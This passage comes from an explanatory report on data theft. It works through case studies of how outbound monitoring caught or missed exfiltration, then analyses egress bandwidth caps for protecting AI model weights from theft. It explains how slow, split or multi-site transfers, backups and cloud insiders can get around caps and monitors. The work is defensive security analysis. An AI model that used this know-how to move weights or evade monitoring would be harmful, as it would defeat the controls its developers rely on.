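If flow records cover 90 of 300 days, a theft completed in one night has a 70% chance of leaving no flow record. The chance falls to 24% for a theft spread over four nights and 3% for one spread over ten. A company may find no sign of data theft in its logs even though a theft occurred, so an announcement that it has "no evidence" of one is of little use without the dates the logs cover.

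Thefts don't happen at random times during an intrusion. A theft is more likely to fall outside the records than the formula suggests if the intruder takes most of the data soon after entry, and less likely if the intruder first spends months looking for the right server.

### Why figures for one theft differ

In the worked example, someone could report the same theft as 40 GB (what crossed the network edge), 160 GB (the files before compression) or 2 TB (what the intruder had access to). Each figure is accurate for what it measures, but newspapers might describe any of them as the amount stolen.

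File counts vary even more than sizes. A mailbox is one file on a disk but may contain 50,000 messages, and an investigator may count an archive as one item or count everything in it. Duplicates also affect the count, because office file stores are full of old drafts and copies of the same presentation. Such differences may explain why the hackers' two file counts for the C-17 theft don't match.

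Those who report how much was taken have different reasons to prefer a large or small figure. A victim worried about customers, regulators or its share price has a reason to announce only what it has confirmed, which in the first week may be very little. Prosecutors may prefer a large figure because it makes the crime more serious. An extortionist wants the victim to fear the worst, and someone selling stolen data wants buyers to think there is a lot of it. Security companies benefit from large figures because they sell protection against such thefts, but they have often seen better evidence than anyone else.

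### Ten petabytes from Tianjin

On 6 February 2026, an account calling itself FlamingChina posted samples of data on Telegram. It claimed to have more than 10 petabytes (10,000 TB) from the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin, which runs calculations for over 6,000 clients, including defence agencies. The main source is Isaac Yee's CNN report, *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China’s supercomputers*. Marc Hofer, a security researcher, contacted someone on Telegram who claimed to be the hacker. This person said they got in through a compromised remote-access domain and extracted the data over about six months.

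Transferring the claimed 10 PB in six months would have required an average speed of 5.1 Gbit/s, day and night, or 55 TB a day (8 × 10¹⁶ bits over about 15.8 million seconds). At that speed, APT1's 6.5 TB would have taken less than three hours. If the 10 PB is the size before compression and compression halved it, the average would still be about 2.5 Gbit/s.

A theft of this size is possible. A supercomputing centre needs fast connections to exchange large datasets with its clients. The theft would take up half of a 10 Gbit/s line, which would be hard to overlook, but only 5% of a 100 Gbit/s line. The thief would also need somewhere to store the data, such as 500 disks of 20 TB each.

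Dakota Cary, a consultant at the security company SentinelOne, told CNN that the hacker had sent the data to many servers, which made an alert less likely. With 100 servers, each would have received only about 51 Mbit/s, but the centre's total outbound traffic would still have risen by 5.1 Gbit/s. Flow records from the centre or its internet provider, if they still exist, could therefore confirm or refute the claim. China's authorities would be best placed to check.

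Experts who saw the samples were more confident about the data's origin than outsiders can be about its volume. Several told CNN that the leak looked genuine on first assessment. The samples included documents marked "secret" in Chinese and simulations of weapons. Cary found them exactly what he would expect from the centre, with material from a wide range of clients. CNN could not verify the origin of the data, FlamingChina's claims or the account the hacker gave Hofer.

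Even if every sample is genuine, the samples show only that the theft was at least as large as the samples combined. A thief with one terabyte could have posted the same files. A buyer would also struggle to check the total, because downloading 10 PB over a 1 Gbit/s line takes two and a half years. FlamingChina had a motive to exaggerate, since it was asking hundreds of thousands of dollars for full access.

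A random test would provide better evidence than samples chosen by the seller, which can't rule out that the seller holds less data than claimed. If a seller supplies a complete list of files with their sizes, investigators can pick 30 at random, with each file's chance of selection proportional to its size, and ask for them. A seller who held only 90% of the listed data would be able to supply all 30 about 4% of the time, and one who held half would almost never be able to.

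### The Berlin state network

In August 2026, criminals stole data from the network of Berlin's state government. The official account of what they took changed within weeks.

On 19 August, n-tv's *Berlin braucht noch Tage für Bewältigung des Hacker-Angriffs* (2026) reported that the theft had not affected any sensitive data. A week later, Pforzheimer Zeitung's *Sensible Daten bei Cyberangriff womöglich doch betroffen* (2026) reported that it might have affected sensitive data after all. Until then, officials had said that only freely available map data had been taken.

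The city then confirmed that someone was trying to extort money from it. Its investigators had found that more data left the department for transport and the environment between 7 and 12 August, and they could not rule out that this included personal data. *Berlin Refuses to Pay Hackers Who Stole Data* (The Hacker News, 2026) says the department first reported an outflow on 7 August but stayed connected to the state network until 14 August. *Cyberattack in Berlin* (DW, 2026) says the hackers went undetected throughout that week, which is hard to reconcile with the department's report on 7 August.

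Berlin had not published a figure for the amount of data taken by the end of August. The only detailed account came from the extortion group Rhysida, which claimed 5.79 TB and about 1.44 million files. If all of it left between 7 and 12 August, the average transfer rate was about 89 Mbit/s, which is believable for a city government's network. Maps and geodata were the largest category on Rhysida's list, so the first official account had some basis, but they made up less than 9% of the claimed files.

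Berlin refused to pay, and the group published the data on 4 September. The published files gave investigators a lower bound they could check file by file, but not the total taken. In his talk *Überblick Land Berlin Cybersicherheitsvorfall*, the German security consultant Atug (2026) puts the data taken at 5.79 TB (1,439,893 files) and the data published at 5.26 TB (1,212,898 files), a difference he calls considerable.

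Part of the difference may come from units, since 5.79 decimal terabytes is 5.27 of the larger binary terabytes, almost exactly the published size. That would still leave about 227,000 files unaccounted for. Allowing for rounding, they could average at most about 75 kB each, compared with 4 MB for the whole collection, so they would have to be mostly very small files, or items that only one of the counts included. If both sizes are in decimal terabytes, the group held back or failed to upload about 530 GB, an average of 2.3 MB per missing file. Both explanations are plausible, and an exact byte count of the published data would probably show which is right.

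The published files also help date the theft, because the collection can't have been finished before the newest file existed. One of the file names Atug lists contains the date 8 July 2026, which fits a theft in August.

A city may know how much data it has lost without knowing whose data it was. On 7 September, a committee of Berlin's state parliament asked for an assessment of the damage. Florian Hauer, the state secretary responsible for digital affairs, replied that he could give only a status report (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, *Wortprotokoll DiDat 19/77*, 2026). Investigators had examined the most critical systems and were still working through the rest. Stefan Ziller, an opposition member, complained that the numbers of files and people affected had so far come mainly from the criminals. The extent of the damage was still unclear the next day, according to Bach's *Wie schlimm ist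 der Datenklau in Berlin wirklich?* (2026).

Software can search 1.2 million files for names and account numbers, but a person still has to decide which people to warn and what to tell them.

On 27 November, more than 15 weeks after the data left, the Bundestag's *Cyberangriff auf die Berliner Landesverwaltung* (2026) reported the federal government's answer to questions about the attack from the AfD, an opposition party in the federal parliament.

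## How often outbound monitoring caught the theft

In the public cases, outbound monitoring rarely stopped a bulk theft. In several, it revealed the theft only after data had left. Victims seldom disclose thefts they stopped early, so no one can calculate a success rate from these cases.

Such a rate could be far from the true one. Suppose monitoring stopped 500 of 1,000 thefts, and victims disclosed one in 50 of the stopped thefts but half of the completed ones. The public record would then contain 10 stopped thefts and 250 completed ones, and monitoring would appear to work less than 4% of the time.

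Some of the best-documented cases involve personal data or government papers rather than designs or source code. Those thefts lead to official inquiries and public statements, so more is known about how monitoring performed. A company that loses designs often doesn't have to explain how it discovered the theft.

### Microsoft interrupts a download

In March 2022, Microsoft stopped a theft of its source code partway through. Lapsus$, an extortion group that often announced its intrusions on the messaging service Telegram, had taken over one account with access to the code. The group posted a screenshot of Microsoft's internal repositories while it was still downloading.

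In a blog post on 22 March, Microsoft said threat intelligence (information about intruders' activity) had already led its staff to investigate the account when the group made its announcement. The announcement made them act faster, and they cut off the group's access mid-operation. The journalist Brian Krebs reported that a member of the group admitted on Telegram that the download had been interrupted.

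Lapsus$ still published a 9 GB archive that unpacked to about 37 GB of code. The group claimed to have about 90% of the Bing Maps code and 45% of the code for the Bing search engine and the Cortana assistant. Incomplete code can still be useful, so the interruption limited the loss but did not prevent it.

Microsoft's staff had a lead from threat intelligence, and the thieves then revealed what they were doing, which a spy would not do. Microsoft didn't credit an alert on outbound traffic. The case is better evidence that a company can cut off a download quickly than that monitoring will detect one.

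### RSA watches its data leave

RSA, an American security company, lost data even though its monitoring worked. In March 2011 it disclosed that intruders had taken information related to SecurID, its login token that displays a regularly changing code.

*'Tricked' RSA Worker Opened Backdoor to APT Attack* (Chabrow, 2011) summarises a blog post by RSA's Uri Rivner about the theft. The intruders emailed two small groups of employees over two days. One employee retrieved the message from a junk-mail folder and opened the attached spreadsheet, which installed a backdoor. The intruders then stole passwords until they reached the servers they wanted. They gathered the data on staging servers inside the network, compressed and encrypted it, and sent password-protected RAR files by FTP to a hijacked machine at a hosting provider. They then collected the files from that machine and deleted them.

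The method used against RSA was close to APT1's. RSA's response team detected the attack while it was under way, but according to iTnews' *Phishing and Flash flaw bagged RSA*, only at the extraction stage, too late to prevent the theft.

Rivner thought the detection might also have made the intruders hurry. In his view, intruders may stay quiet for a long time if they feel safe, but move much faster and finish the "noisy" part of the job if they fear discovery. He inferred this from the timing, and nothing published confirms it. If he is right, a defender who finds an intruder should block the routes out before doing anything the intruder might notice, such as resetting a password.

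Coviello (2011), RSA's executive chairman, told Congress in *Written Testimony* that discovering the attack in progress had allowed the company to warn its customers quickly. A week later, he credited NetWitness, a system for recording and analysing network traffic, with letting RSA see the attack, minimise the damage and determine "exactly what was taken" (Silicon UK, *RSA Says SecurID Was Hacked By A ‘Nation State’*).

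RSA had a commercial reason to praise NetWitness, because RSA had announced in April that it was buying the product's maker. However, someone close to RSA had already told Chabrow that NetWitness's technology and staff helped identify the attack, and that purchase talks had begun before RSA disclosed the theft.

Outsiders can't check how much damage the monitoring prevented, because RSA didn't publish the volume or exact contents of the stolen files. eWeek's *RSA Blames SecurID Breach on Two Attacker Groups, Unnamed Country* (2011) reports that RSA withheld details so that the intruders wouldn't learn how much it had discovered. It also reports that thieves used the stolen information in May to attack at least one major American defence contractor. Coviello told Congress that he knew of only one such attack, and that the target had said it failed.

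Press reports at the time said that the intruders had stolen seeds, the secret values from which SecurID tokens compute their codes. Coviello insisted that they had taken nothing directly usable. If each seed took 16 bytes, the seeds for 40 million tokens would fit in 640 MB, which takes less than nine minutes to send at 10 Mbit/s. A team that saw the transfer begin would have hardly any time to act.

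### An expired certificate at Equifax

At Equifax, the credit-reporting company, the device that should have revealed the theft was switched on but couldn't read the traffic. The most authoritative account is *Data Protection* (2018), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. The intruders got in through the online portal where consumers dispute errors in their credit records, and accessed personal information on at least 145.5 million people.

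The Equifax attackers found a database containing unencrypted credentials, used them to get into further databases, and ran about 9,000 queries without anyone noticing, according to Fortune (2018). The theft went on for 76 days, until 29 July 2017, at an average of about 118 queries a day. Packet Storm's *US government releases post-mortem report on Equifax hack* quotes the GAO's finding that the attackers took the data out in small increments over ordinary encrypted web connections.

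Equifax had a device to inspect network traffic, but it needed a valid digital certificate to examine encrypted connections. According to the GAO report, as quoted by SecureWorld, the certificate had expired about ten months before the breach, and the device had let encrypted traffic through uninspected since. An administrator discovered the fault during routine checks, installed a new certificate, and recognised signs of an intrusion once inspection resumed.

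By then the device had been unable to inspect encrypted traffic for about a year, including the 76 days. The House Oversight Committee, which ran its own inquiry, puts the lapse at 19 months. By either figure, the lapse began long before the theft, so the intruders didn't have to defeat the inspection. It was part of a general failure of maintenance. The committee also found that Equifax had let more than 300 certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains.

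The GAO based its description of the certificate on what Equifax officials reported. The company had little to gain from inventing a lapse that made it look careless, although an expired certificate is less embarrassing than a team that ignored alerts. Equifax's investigation also identified detection as only one of four major factors, along with identification, poor separation between databases, and data governance.

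Flow records would still have worked while the certificate was out of date. A post on the Shostack + Friends Blog raises the question of whether the dispute database normally connected to the other databases, and whether a company would notice the extra connections. Those connections would probably have been a better sign of the theft than the volume of data. If each person's record took 200 bytes, the whole theft would be about 29 GB, or 380 MB a day. A public web portal is likely to be busy, and when Marchetti and colleagues added 500 MB a day to a busy machine, it typically ranked only about 48th most suspicious.

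### Five years in Bulgaria's government networks

On 18 November 2026, Bulgaria disclosed that hackers had been taking documents from its government networks since 2021. The digital minister, Ivan Vassilev, said they took more than 130 GB, or 62 million pages, according to The Straits Times' *Bulgaria uncovers five-year cyberespionage operation* (2026). The documents covered almost every area of government, including cabinet work and correspondence between ministries.

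Spread over five years, the volume is small:

130 GB ÷ (5 × 365 days) = 71 MB a day

That is about 0.007 Mbit/s, or roughly one three-hundredth of the average rate of APT1's largest known theft. "Since 2021" could mean any month of that year, so the average up to August 2026 is between 63 and 77 MB a day, an amount an employee can send by emailing a few presentations.

The page count was probably calculated from the data volume. Dividing 130 GB by 62 million gives 2.1 kB a page, about the size of a page of plain text, and CP24's *Bulgaria uncovers ‘longest and largest’ recorded cyber spying operation against state* (2026) describes the data as "equivalent to" that many pages. Scans and formatted documents take up much more space per page, so the hackers may have taken far fewer than 62 million pages.

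In August 2026, a new national monitoring system detected suspicious activity, which led to the discovery of an operation that had lasted about five years. The ministry was still installing the system at the time, according to *Government Uncovers Apparent Years-Long Breach of Administrative Networks* (2026), a report by the Bulgarian news agency BTA. The installation project had begun about nine months earlier, on 6 November 2025, with a budget of €82.8 million and a completion date two years after the start, according to BTA's *Cybersecurity Capabilities Project Is in Advanced Implementation*.

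Bulgaria's Ministry of Innovation and Digital Transformation says in *Държавата прекъсна най-продължителната известна кибершпионска операция срещу българската администрация* that the operation went unnoticed for years because the earlier defences were not integrated, and that it would most likely have stayed hidden indefinitely without the new integrated system. The ministry is praising an expensive project that it runs, but its explanation is plausible. The hackers moved between parts of the network through which institutions exchange documents, so any one ministry that saw only its own part would have seen only some of their activity.

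None of these accounts specifies what the system detected. It could equally have been outgoing data, a strange login or a backdoor contacting its server. At 71 MB a day, volume alone would have been a weak sign. In tests by Marchetti and colleagues, adding 100 MB to a typical machine's daily traffic moved the machine up only to 64th place in the ranking. The CUSUM detector in the earlier example would never have accumulated an excess this small, because its allowance was 1 GB a day.

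The hackers may not have sent the same amount every day, though. If they collected new documents once a month, each batch would have averaged about 2.2 GB, which is much easier to detect. Vassilev believes several hacking groups were involved, so the pattern may also have differed between groups.

It is also unclear how investigators arrived at the figure of more than 130 GB. If the old defences missed the theft for years, the records from those years are probably incomplete, and the true total may be well above 130 GB. Vassilev said there was no evidence that the hackers had taken citizens' personal data or that any of the documents had appeared on the dark web. Spies have no reason to publish what they steal, so the documents' absence there is weak evidence of who has them.

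The ministry plans 90 days of closer monitoring in case the hackers return. At their previous average rate, they would take only 6.4 GB in that time, and patient intruders might wait until the monitoring ends. Prosecutors will examine whether state institutions share responsibility for the long delay in discovering the operation.

### The outcomes compared

The table adds several thefts from earlier sections, including the one NXP learned of through an airline's investigation.

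| Victim | Outcome | Volume | Duration | What first revealed it | Was monitoring in place? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2022 | Interrupted | About 37 GB of code published | Not published | Threat intelligence, then the thieves' announcement | Not described |
| RSA, 2011 | Seen too late | Not published | Not published | Network monitoring, during the transfer | Yes |
| Berlin, 2026 | Seen too late, by one account | 5.79 TB claimed by the thieves | About five days | A department's report of an outflow | Apparently, but accounts conflict |
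| Equifax, 2017 | Missed for 76 days | Data on at least 145.5 million people | 76 days | Traffic inspection, after the certificate's renewal | Yes, but blind to encrypted traffic |
| Bulgaria, 2021–2026 | Missed for about five years | More than 130 GB | About five years | A new monitoring system | Only separate, unconnected defences before |
| NXP, 2017–2020 | Missed for about two years | Not published | More than two years | Another victim's investigation | Not described; strengthened afterwards |
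| Chimera's long-term victim in Taiwan, 2018–2019 | Missed for 13 months | Not published | 13 months | Suspicious activity during a network upgrade | Not described |
| InfoTrax, to 2016 | Missed for almost two years | Not published | Almost two years | A full disk | None that noticed 17 visits |
| CrowdSec, 2026 | Missed for 117 days | About 170 repositories | One day | The code's appearance on a forum | Not for downloads from GitHub |

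For some victims the duration is that of the whole intrusion, because nobody has published when the data left.

Network monitoring gave the first sign of the theft in at most four of the nine cases: RSA, Equifax, Berlin and Bulgaria. The number may be lower because the Bulgarian system may have detected something other than outgoing data, and accounts of the Berlin case disagree. At least some data left the network in all nine cases.

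### Who discovers intrusions

Incident-response companies publish broader figures, but these cover the discovery of intrusions, not of outbound transfers. In Mandiant's investigations, the share of victims that discovered the intrusion themselves rose from 43% in 2024 to 52% in 2025, while the share told by an outside organisation fell from 43% to 34%.

The longer record doesn't show steady progress. Kutscher gives the share of victims that discovered the intrusion themselves for every year since 2011.

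| Year | Victim discovered it | Someone else revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 6% | 94% |
| 2014 | 31% | 69% |
| 2017 | 62% | 38% |
| 2020 | 59% | 41% |
| 2022 | 37% | 63% |
| 2024 | 43% | 57% |
| 2025 | 52% | 48% |

Victims improved greatly between 2011 and 2017, but the 2025 result is ten points below the 2017 peak. Part of the variation probably comes from changes in who hires Mandiant and which criminals are active each year. The very low starting point has some support from a 2011 study by the telecommunications company Verizon, cited by Coviello, in which third parties had notified the victim in 86% of breaches.

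Ransomware complicates the recent figures because the intruders often announce themselves, as they did in 44% of Mandiant's 2025 ransomware cases. Victims discovered the intrusion themselves in another 41%. If ransomware accounted for 13% of all the investigations, as Kutscher's breakdown suggests, then about 54% of the other victims found the intrusion themselves and about 37% heard from an outside organisation. These non-ransomware cases include thieves who wanted to stay hidden, but also many intruders who didn't.

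Even the 52% overstates what monitoring achieves, because Kutscher counts a discovery as internal if an employee reports something suspicious, with or without an alert. Intruders had been in the network for a median of 25 days when an outside organisation told the victim, compared with nine days when the victim found the intrusion itself. At a steady 10 Mbit/s, an intruder could move almost a terabyte in nine days.

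Mandiant found evidence of data theft in 40% of its 2025 investigations. The other 60% include cases where intruders were stopped before they took anything, never intended to steal data, or stole data without leaving a trace. Separating these cases would better show how often defenders succeed, but the published totals don't allow it. Extortion accounted for two fifths of the cases with evidence of theft, and those victims would probably have learned of the theft eventually even without monitoring.

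### Patient intruders or poor monitoring

The poor record may mean that monitoring cannot detect patient intruders, or that it was usually absent or badly run.

The individual cases mostly point to poor monitoring. Equifax's administrator recognised signs of the intrusion once inspection resumed, so the traffic had been recognisable all along. Even before it was finished, Bulgaria's new system exposed an operation that the old defences had missed for years. CrowdSec's code left through GitHub, where the company wasn't watching for downloads.

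CyCraft's account of Chimera's two victims in Taiwan covers two days at the one it was already monitoring and 13 months at the other. The difference suggests that monitoring helped, but CyCraft sells the monitoring service, and the two companies may have differed in many other ways. The service also monitors the computers themselves, so the case supports monitoring in general more than it supports monitoring outbound traffic.

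However, the public record is biased towards cases of poor monitoring, because a theft becomes public only if someone discovers it. When poor monitoring misses a theft, the company may later repair the monitoring and find the intruder, as Equifax did. A patient intruder who gets past good monitoring may never be found, because there may be nothing to repair. Published cases would therefore suggest that poor monitoring was to blame even if good monitoring also failed often.

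The rate of the theft helps to separate the two explanations. If a transfer as fast as APT1's largest went unnoticed for ten months, poor monitoring is the more likely reason. But even a well-run system that looks only at volume would probably miss a theft as slow as Bulgaria's 71 MB a day, so detection would have to rely on other signs.

RSA fits neither explanation, since its monitoring worked and the intruders weren't especially patient once they began sending files. Its staff needed to cut the connection sooner. Berlin may have had the same problem on a larger scale. If the department did report the outflow on 7 August, disconnecting it that day could have saved most of the data. A better detector would have helped either victim little unless it could also block the transfer or someone on duty had the authority to block it.

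Simulated thefts avoid the bias in published cases, because the tester knows about every attempt. Picus's customers blocked 3% of such attempts in 2025, though a simulation may be easier or harder to stop than a real intruder. A better estimate would require companies to report interrupted transfers confidentially, as pilots report near misses. Each report would need to include what raised the first alert, how much data had already left and how long someone took to cut the connection.

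## Capping outbound traffic around model weights

An egress cap enforces a limit on how much data can leave a protected zone in a given time, which gives defenders longer to notice a theft and stop it. It suits AI models because their weights are large compared with the text they produce. A token (a word or piece of a word) takes about 4 bytes as plain text, so a 1,000-token answer is about 4 kB, and 1 TB of weights equals about 250 million such answers. In principle, a company could set a cap that lets the answers out but makes the weights take weeks to steal, even if an intruder controls every computer in the zone.

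Most victims in the earlier cases couldn't have protected their files with a cap on outbound traffic. An aircraft maker sends drawings to its suppliers all day, so a cap high enough to allow that traffic would also let a design archive through.

### From a 2024 proposal to hardware limits

Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, compared the size of a model with all the text its servers would produce over its lifetime. He started from Chinchilla scaling, a rule of thumb that recommends about 20 tokens of training text per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights). A developer that expected to generate vastly more text than it trained on would do better to spend more on training. He therefore expected the lifetime output of a company's best model to be at most 10 to 100 times its training text, and possibly less than the training text. In addition,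 most of the tokens a model processes are prompts, which come from outside and don't need to leave again. He acknowledged that the argument is weaker for cheaper models, which companies run in much greater volume.

He gave the example of an imagined future GPT-6 with 100 TB of weights that writes a 100,000-token book for each of 8 billion people. The table adds a row for uncompressed text.

| Data sent per token | Total output | Compared with the weights |
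|---|---|---|
| 4 bytes (plain text) | 3,200 TB | 32 times as large |
| 1 bit | 100 TB | Equal |
| 0.1 bit | 10 TB | A tenth |

The example works only if the company compresses the output heavily. Greenblatt suggested running a weaker model, one the company could accept losing, both inside and outside the zone. Both copies predict the strong model's answer token by token, and the zone sends out only the information needed to correct the predictions. In a small experiment by Fabien Roger, this took less than one bit per token. Greenblatt thought 0.1 bits per token unlikely without further measures, such as training the strong model to write more predictably. His 100 TB figure also doesn't account for efficiency gains that could make the weights much smaller and the comparison less favourable.

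Greenblatt, who said he was no security expert, estimated about a 25% chance that compression and upload limits would cheaply force thieves to break into the building, and about a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence.

Later in 2024, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published a wider study of weight theft for the American research organisation RAND. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, summarises it in *Securing AI Model Weights*. According to that summary, the study identifies 38 methods of attack and defines five security levels. The highest, SL5, is for defence against the most capable states.

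Anthropic introduced a cap in May 2025 as part of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" around the systems that hold weights, and calls them more experimental than the company's other measures. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed, which implies that they weren't yet that low. A more immediate benefit was that staff had to find out what data was leaving and why. ASL-3 wasn't meant to protect against state programmes that specifically target the company, although patient state spies have the most time to work under a cap.

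*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls for much more. It is a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force, and its contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, who don't necessarily endorse all of it. The draft places the weights in "Weight Enclaves" inside a network with no outside connections, and requires hardware to limit each enclave's outbound rate. An intruder who takes over a server can change a limit set in that server's software, but can't make a slow physical link faster. The limit is meant to prevent theft even if nobody detects the attempt.

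### What developers and NIST have published since

In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that, after initial discussions, it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By 19 October it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, mostly to measure the lost productivity, and planned to move systems that run models into isolated environments "in the near future". It also promised to keep its protections at least as rigorous as they were, but reserved the right to change the methods. It hasn't published its egress limits in bits per second, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. The company redacts parts of its public roadmap to avoid helping attackers, which plausibly explains why it hasn't published the limits.

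OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encrypted weights, rate-limited access to the parameters of unreleased models, and "restricted egress by default" where models run. These measures may not amount to an egress cap, because restricting egress can mean permitting only certain destinations, and limiting staff access to parameters doesn't necessarily limit the traffic leaving the data centre. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* refers to RAND's security levels but doesn't specify an egress cap.

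In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft for NIST, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) note in one sentence that some high-security AI data centres can limit the rate of traffic through their gateways in both directions. They don't explain how to choose the limit. Following the draft is voluntary for private companies, but the law firm Wiley points out in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that earlier NIST publications have become contract requirements.

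### Choosing the limit

A company needs four figures to choose a cap: the size of the weights, the legitimate outbound traffic, the time it takes to detect and shut off a theft, and a safety margin. The size of the weights is:

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Kimi K2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. At 8 bits each, they take up about 1 TB. DeepSeek-V3, another Chinese open-weight model, has 671 billion parameters and takes up about 0.7 TB at the same precision. Guo and Tomlinson describe AI hardware moving from 32-bit and 64-bit numbers towards 16 and 8 bits, which shrinks the file for a given number of parameters. A thief may be able to compress the weights further, so the company should base its cap on the size of the smallest copy worth stealing.

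To estimate legitimate traffic, Greenblatt quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company generated about 100 billion words a day. At 6 bytes a word, including the space, that is 600 GB a day, or an average of 56 Mbit/s. If an intruder could use all of a cap set just above that rate, they could move 1 TB out in about 40 hours. Greenblatt assumes that GPT-4, then the strongest model, produced a tenth of those words, so it would have needed only 5.6 Mbit/s. At that rate, moving 1 TB takes more than 16 days. A company should therefore give its most valuable model its own zone and cap.

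Legitimate traffic includes more than the text of answers. When each token is sent in its own message so that users can read along, the addresses and headers can add more data than the text itself contains. A commenter on Greenblatt's proposal pointed out that staff also run large automated tests and download the results. Greenblatt's solution was to move such work to computers next to the protected zone and cap the traffic leaving those computers too.

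The cap then has to satisfy:

cap in bits per second ≤ 8 × bytes ÷ (response time in seconds × margin)

Suppose an alert appears within 2 hours of the start of a theft, staff need another 8 hours to confirm it, and shutting off the traffic takes 2 more. The response time is then 12 hours. With a tenfold safety margin, the cap must be low enough that the theft would take at least five days.

| Cap | Time to steal 1 TB | Multiple of the response time | Share taken in 12 hours | Acceptable? |
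|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 1.9 | 54% | No |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days | 19 | 5.4% | Yes |

The highest acceptable cap is 18.5 Mbit/s. The theft should take ten times as long as the response because a response that takes 12 hours in a test could take three days over a holiday weekend. At a cap of 10 Mbit/s, the theft would still take about three times as long as that slower response.

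The calculation assumes that the company detects the transfer. If it doesn't, the cap has to keep the theft from finishing until someone discovers the intruder another way. Mandiant reports a median of 122 days for espionage intrusions and an average of 393 days for BRICKSTORM intrusions. Making a 1 TB theft last that long, with no margin, would require a cap of 0.76 or 0.24 Mbit/s, respectively. The lower cap allows about 7,400 tokens of plain text a second, enough for roughly 150 people each receiving 50 tokens a second. Compressing output to one bit per token would raise that to about 4,700 people. Caps this low are much better suited to an AI company automating its own research, the main use Thiergart and colleagues have in mind, than to a public chatbot.

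Legitimate traffic also varies during the day, and the intruder can use whatever capacity is left. Suppose a service averages 4 Mbit/s (43 GB a day) but needs 10 Mbit/s at its busiest. A cap of 10 Mbit/s alone lets up to 108 GB leave each day, enough to steal 1 TB in about 9 days. Adding a daily limit of 50 GB still allows the peak rate but raises the time needed to at least 20 days. To finish in 20 days, the intruder would have to crowd out every legitimate answer, and users would probably complain long before then.

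Even a slow theft succeeds if the thief can return for the remaining pieces. Greenblatt suggested regularly reordering the model's internal units, which doesn't change its answers. Pieces copied before and after a reordering don't fit together, so the thief has to work out how they correspond or start again.

The equipment that enforces the cap should be as simple as possible and separate from the computers it limits. Greenblatt proposed several independent meters on the outgoing fibre and a cable that physically can't carry data faster than a set rate. The company also has to cap every other way out, including the separate network that administrators use to restart and repair servers. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a stricter design with one-way links, but says its limited connectivity and fixed software make it unsuitable for general use.

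### Traffic that doesn't fit under the cap

Copying a new model to another data centre is the most obvious exception. Sending 1 TB in an hour takes 2.2 Gbit/s, more than 200 times the 10 Mbit/s cap. The cap limits only outbound traffic, so a site that runs the model can receive its copy at full speed, and only the site that distributes copies needs an exception. The company can restrict that exception to listed destinations and a short period, and should require a second person to approve it, as Anthropic already does for employees' access to weights. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues allows no such exception and requires any transfer above the limit to be made on encrypted physical media.

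Training one model across several data centres is harder to accommodate under a cap on outbound traffic. The sites have to exchange gradients, which are corrections to the weights and contain one number per parameter. For a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits per number, one full exchange is 2 TB and would take 18.5 days at 10 Mbit/s. Guo and Tomlinson describe Microsoft connecting data centres with dedicated fibre so that they can train together almost in real time. Thiergart and colleagues concede that such training may be infeasible under their standard, and suggest, as a speculative alternative, exchanging gradients once a day on physical media. A company could instead treat the connected sites as one zone and cap the traffic leaving it, but the security of the weights would then depend on the links between the sites. The draft leaves open whether anyone can secure long-distance links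 against a state.

Running the same model at many sites multiplies the total outbound traffic allowed if each site has its own cap. With 20 sites capped at 10 Mbit/s each, an intruder inside all of them can copy a different twentieth of the weights from each and have the full 1 TB in 11 hours. To keep the original nine days, the sites must share 10 Mbit/s, or 0.5 Mbit/s each. Fixed shares waste capacity when one site is busy and another idle, but a central system that reallocates them gives intruders another target. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) warns that an intruder who takes over management systems can spread across a whole cluster of computers. If sites share such a system, an intruder could also reach all of them without attacking each one separately.

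Images and video undermine the assumption that outputs are small. At 1 MB per picture, a service that produces a million pictures a day sends out 1 TB daily, as much data as the weights in the worked example. A one-minute video at 5 Mbit/s takes up 37.5 MB, as much as 9 million tokens of text. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their cap works only if outputs are much smaller than the model, and they require other controls when they aren't. Putting image and video models in their own zone would at least keep their traffic from raising the text model's cap. An operator may also be able to send out a compact description of each picture and have a less valuable model outside the zone draw it.

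Backups can put copies of the weights outside the cap. During a long training run, the computers regularly save checkpoints so that they can resume after a failure. As the Foundation for American Innovation points out, each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model. If the company stores checkpoints with an ordinary backup provider, a thief can avoid the cap by attacking the provider. Backups need to stay inside the capped zone or go to another zone with equally strict limits. Encrypting them also helps if the keys are stored elsewhere.

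The cap also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive. Greenblatt proposed a building with a single entrance, searches of everyone leaving, and maintenance in groups whose members watch one another. But if the company routinely ships weights on drives, guards will be used to seeing drives leave. Each shipment should have a record of who handled it, and the decryption key should travel separately, so that someone who steals only the drive can't read the weights.

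### Copies at cloud providers

Claude runs in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and in late 2025 a critic argued publicly that this broke one of Anthropic's commitments. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy at the time, Anthropic committed to being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The policy included corporate espionage teams among those attackers but excluded sophisticated insiders, meaning insiders who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights.

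The critic argued that an executive-backed espionage team at one of the three providers could reach the computers running Claude and extract the weights without much difficulty. The critic didn't consider Anthropic's choice especially reckless, and estimated a 6% chance that any of the three would think such a theft worth attempting within a year.

An Anthropic security official replied that ASL-3 protections apply in all the company's cloud environments, but wouldn't discuss particular partnerships. Another employee said this threat fell under the exclusion for sophisticated insiders, and doubted that executives would approve such a theft.

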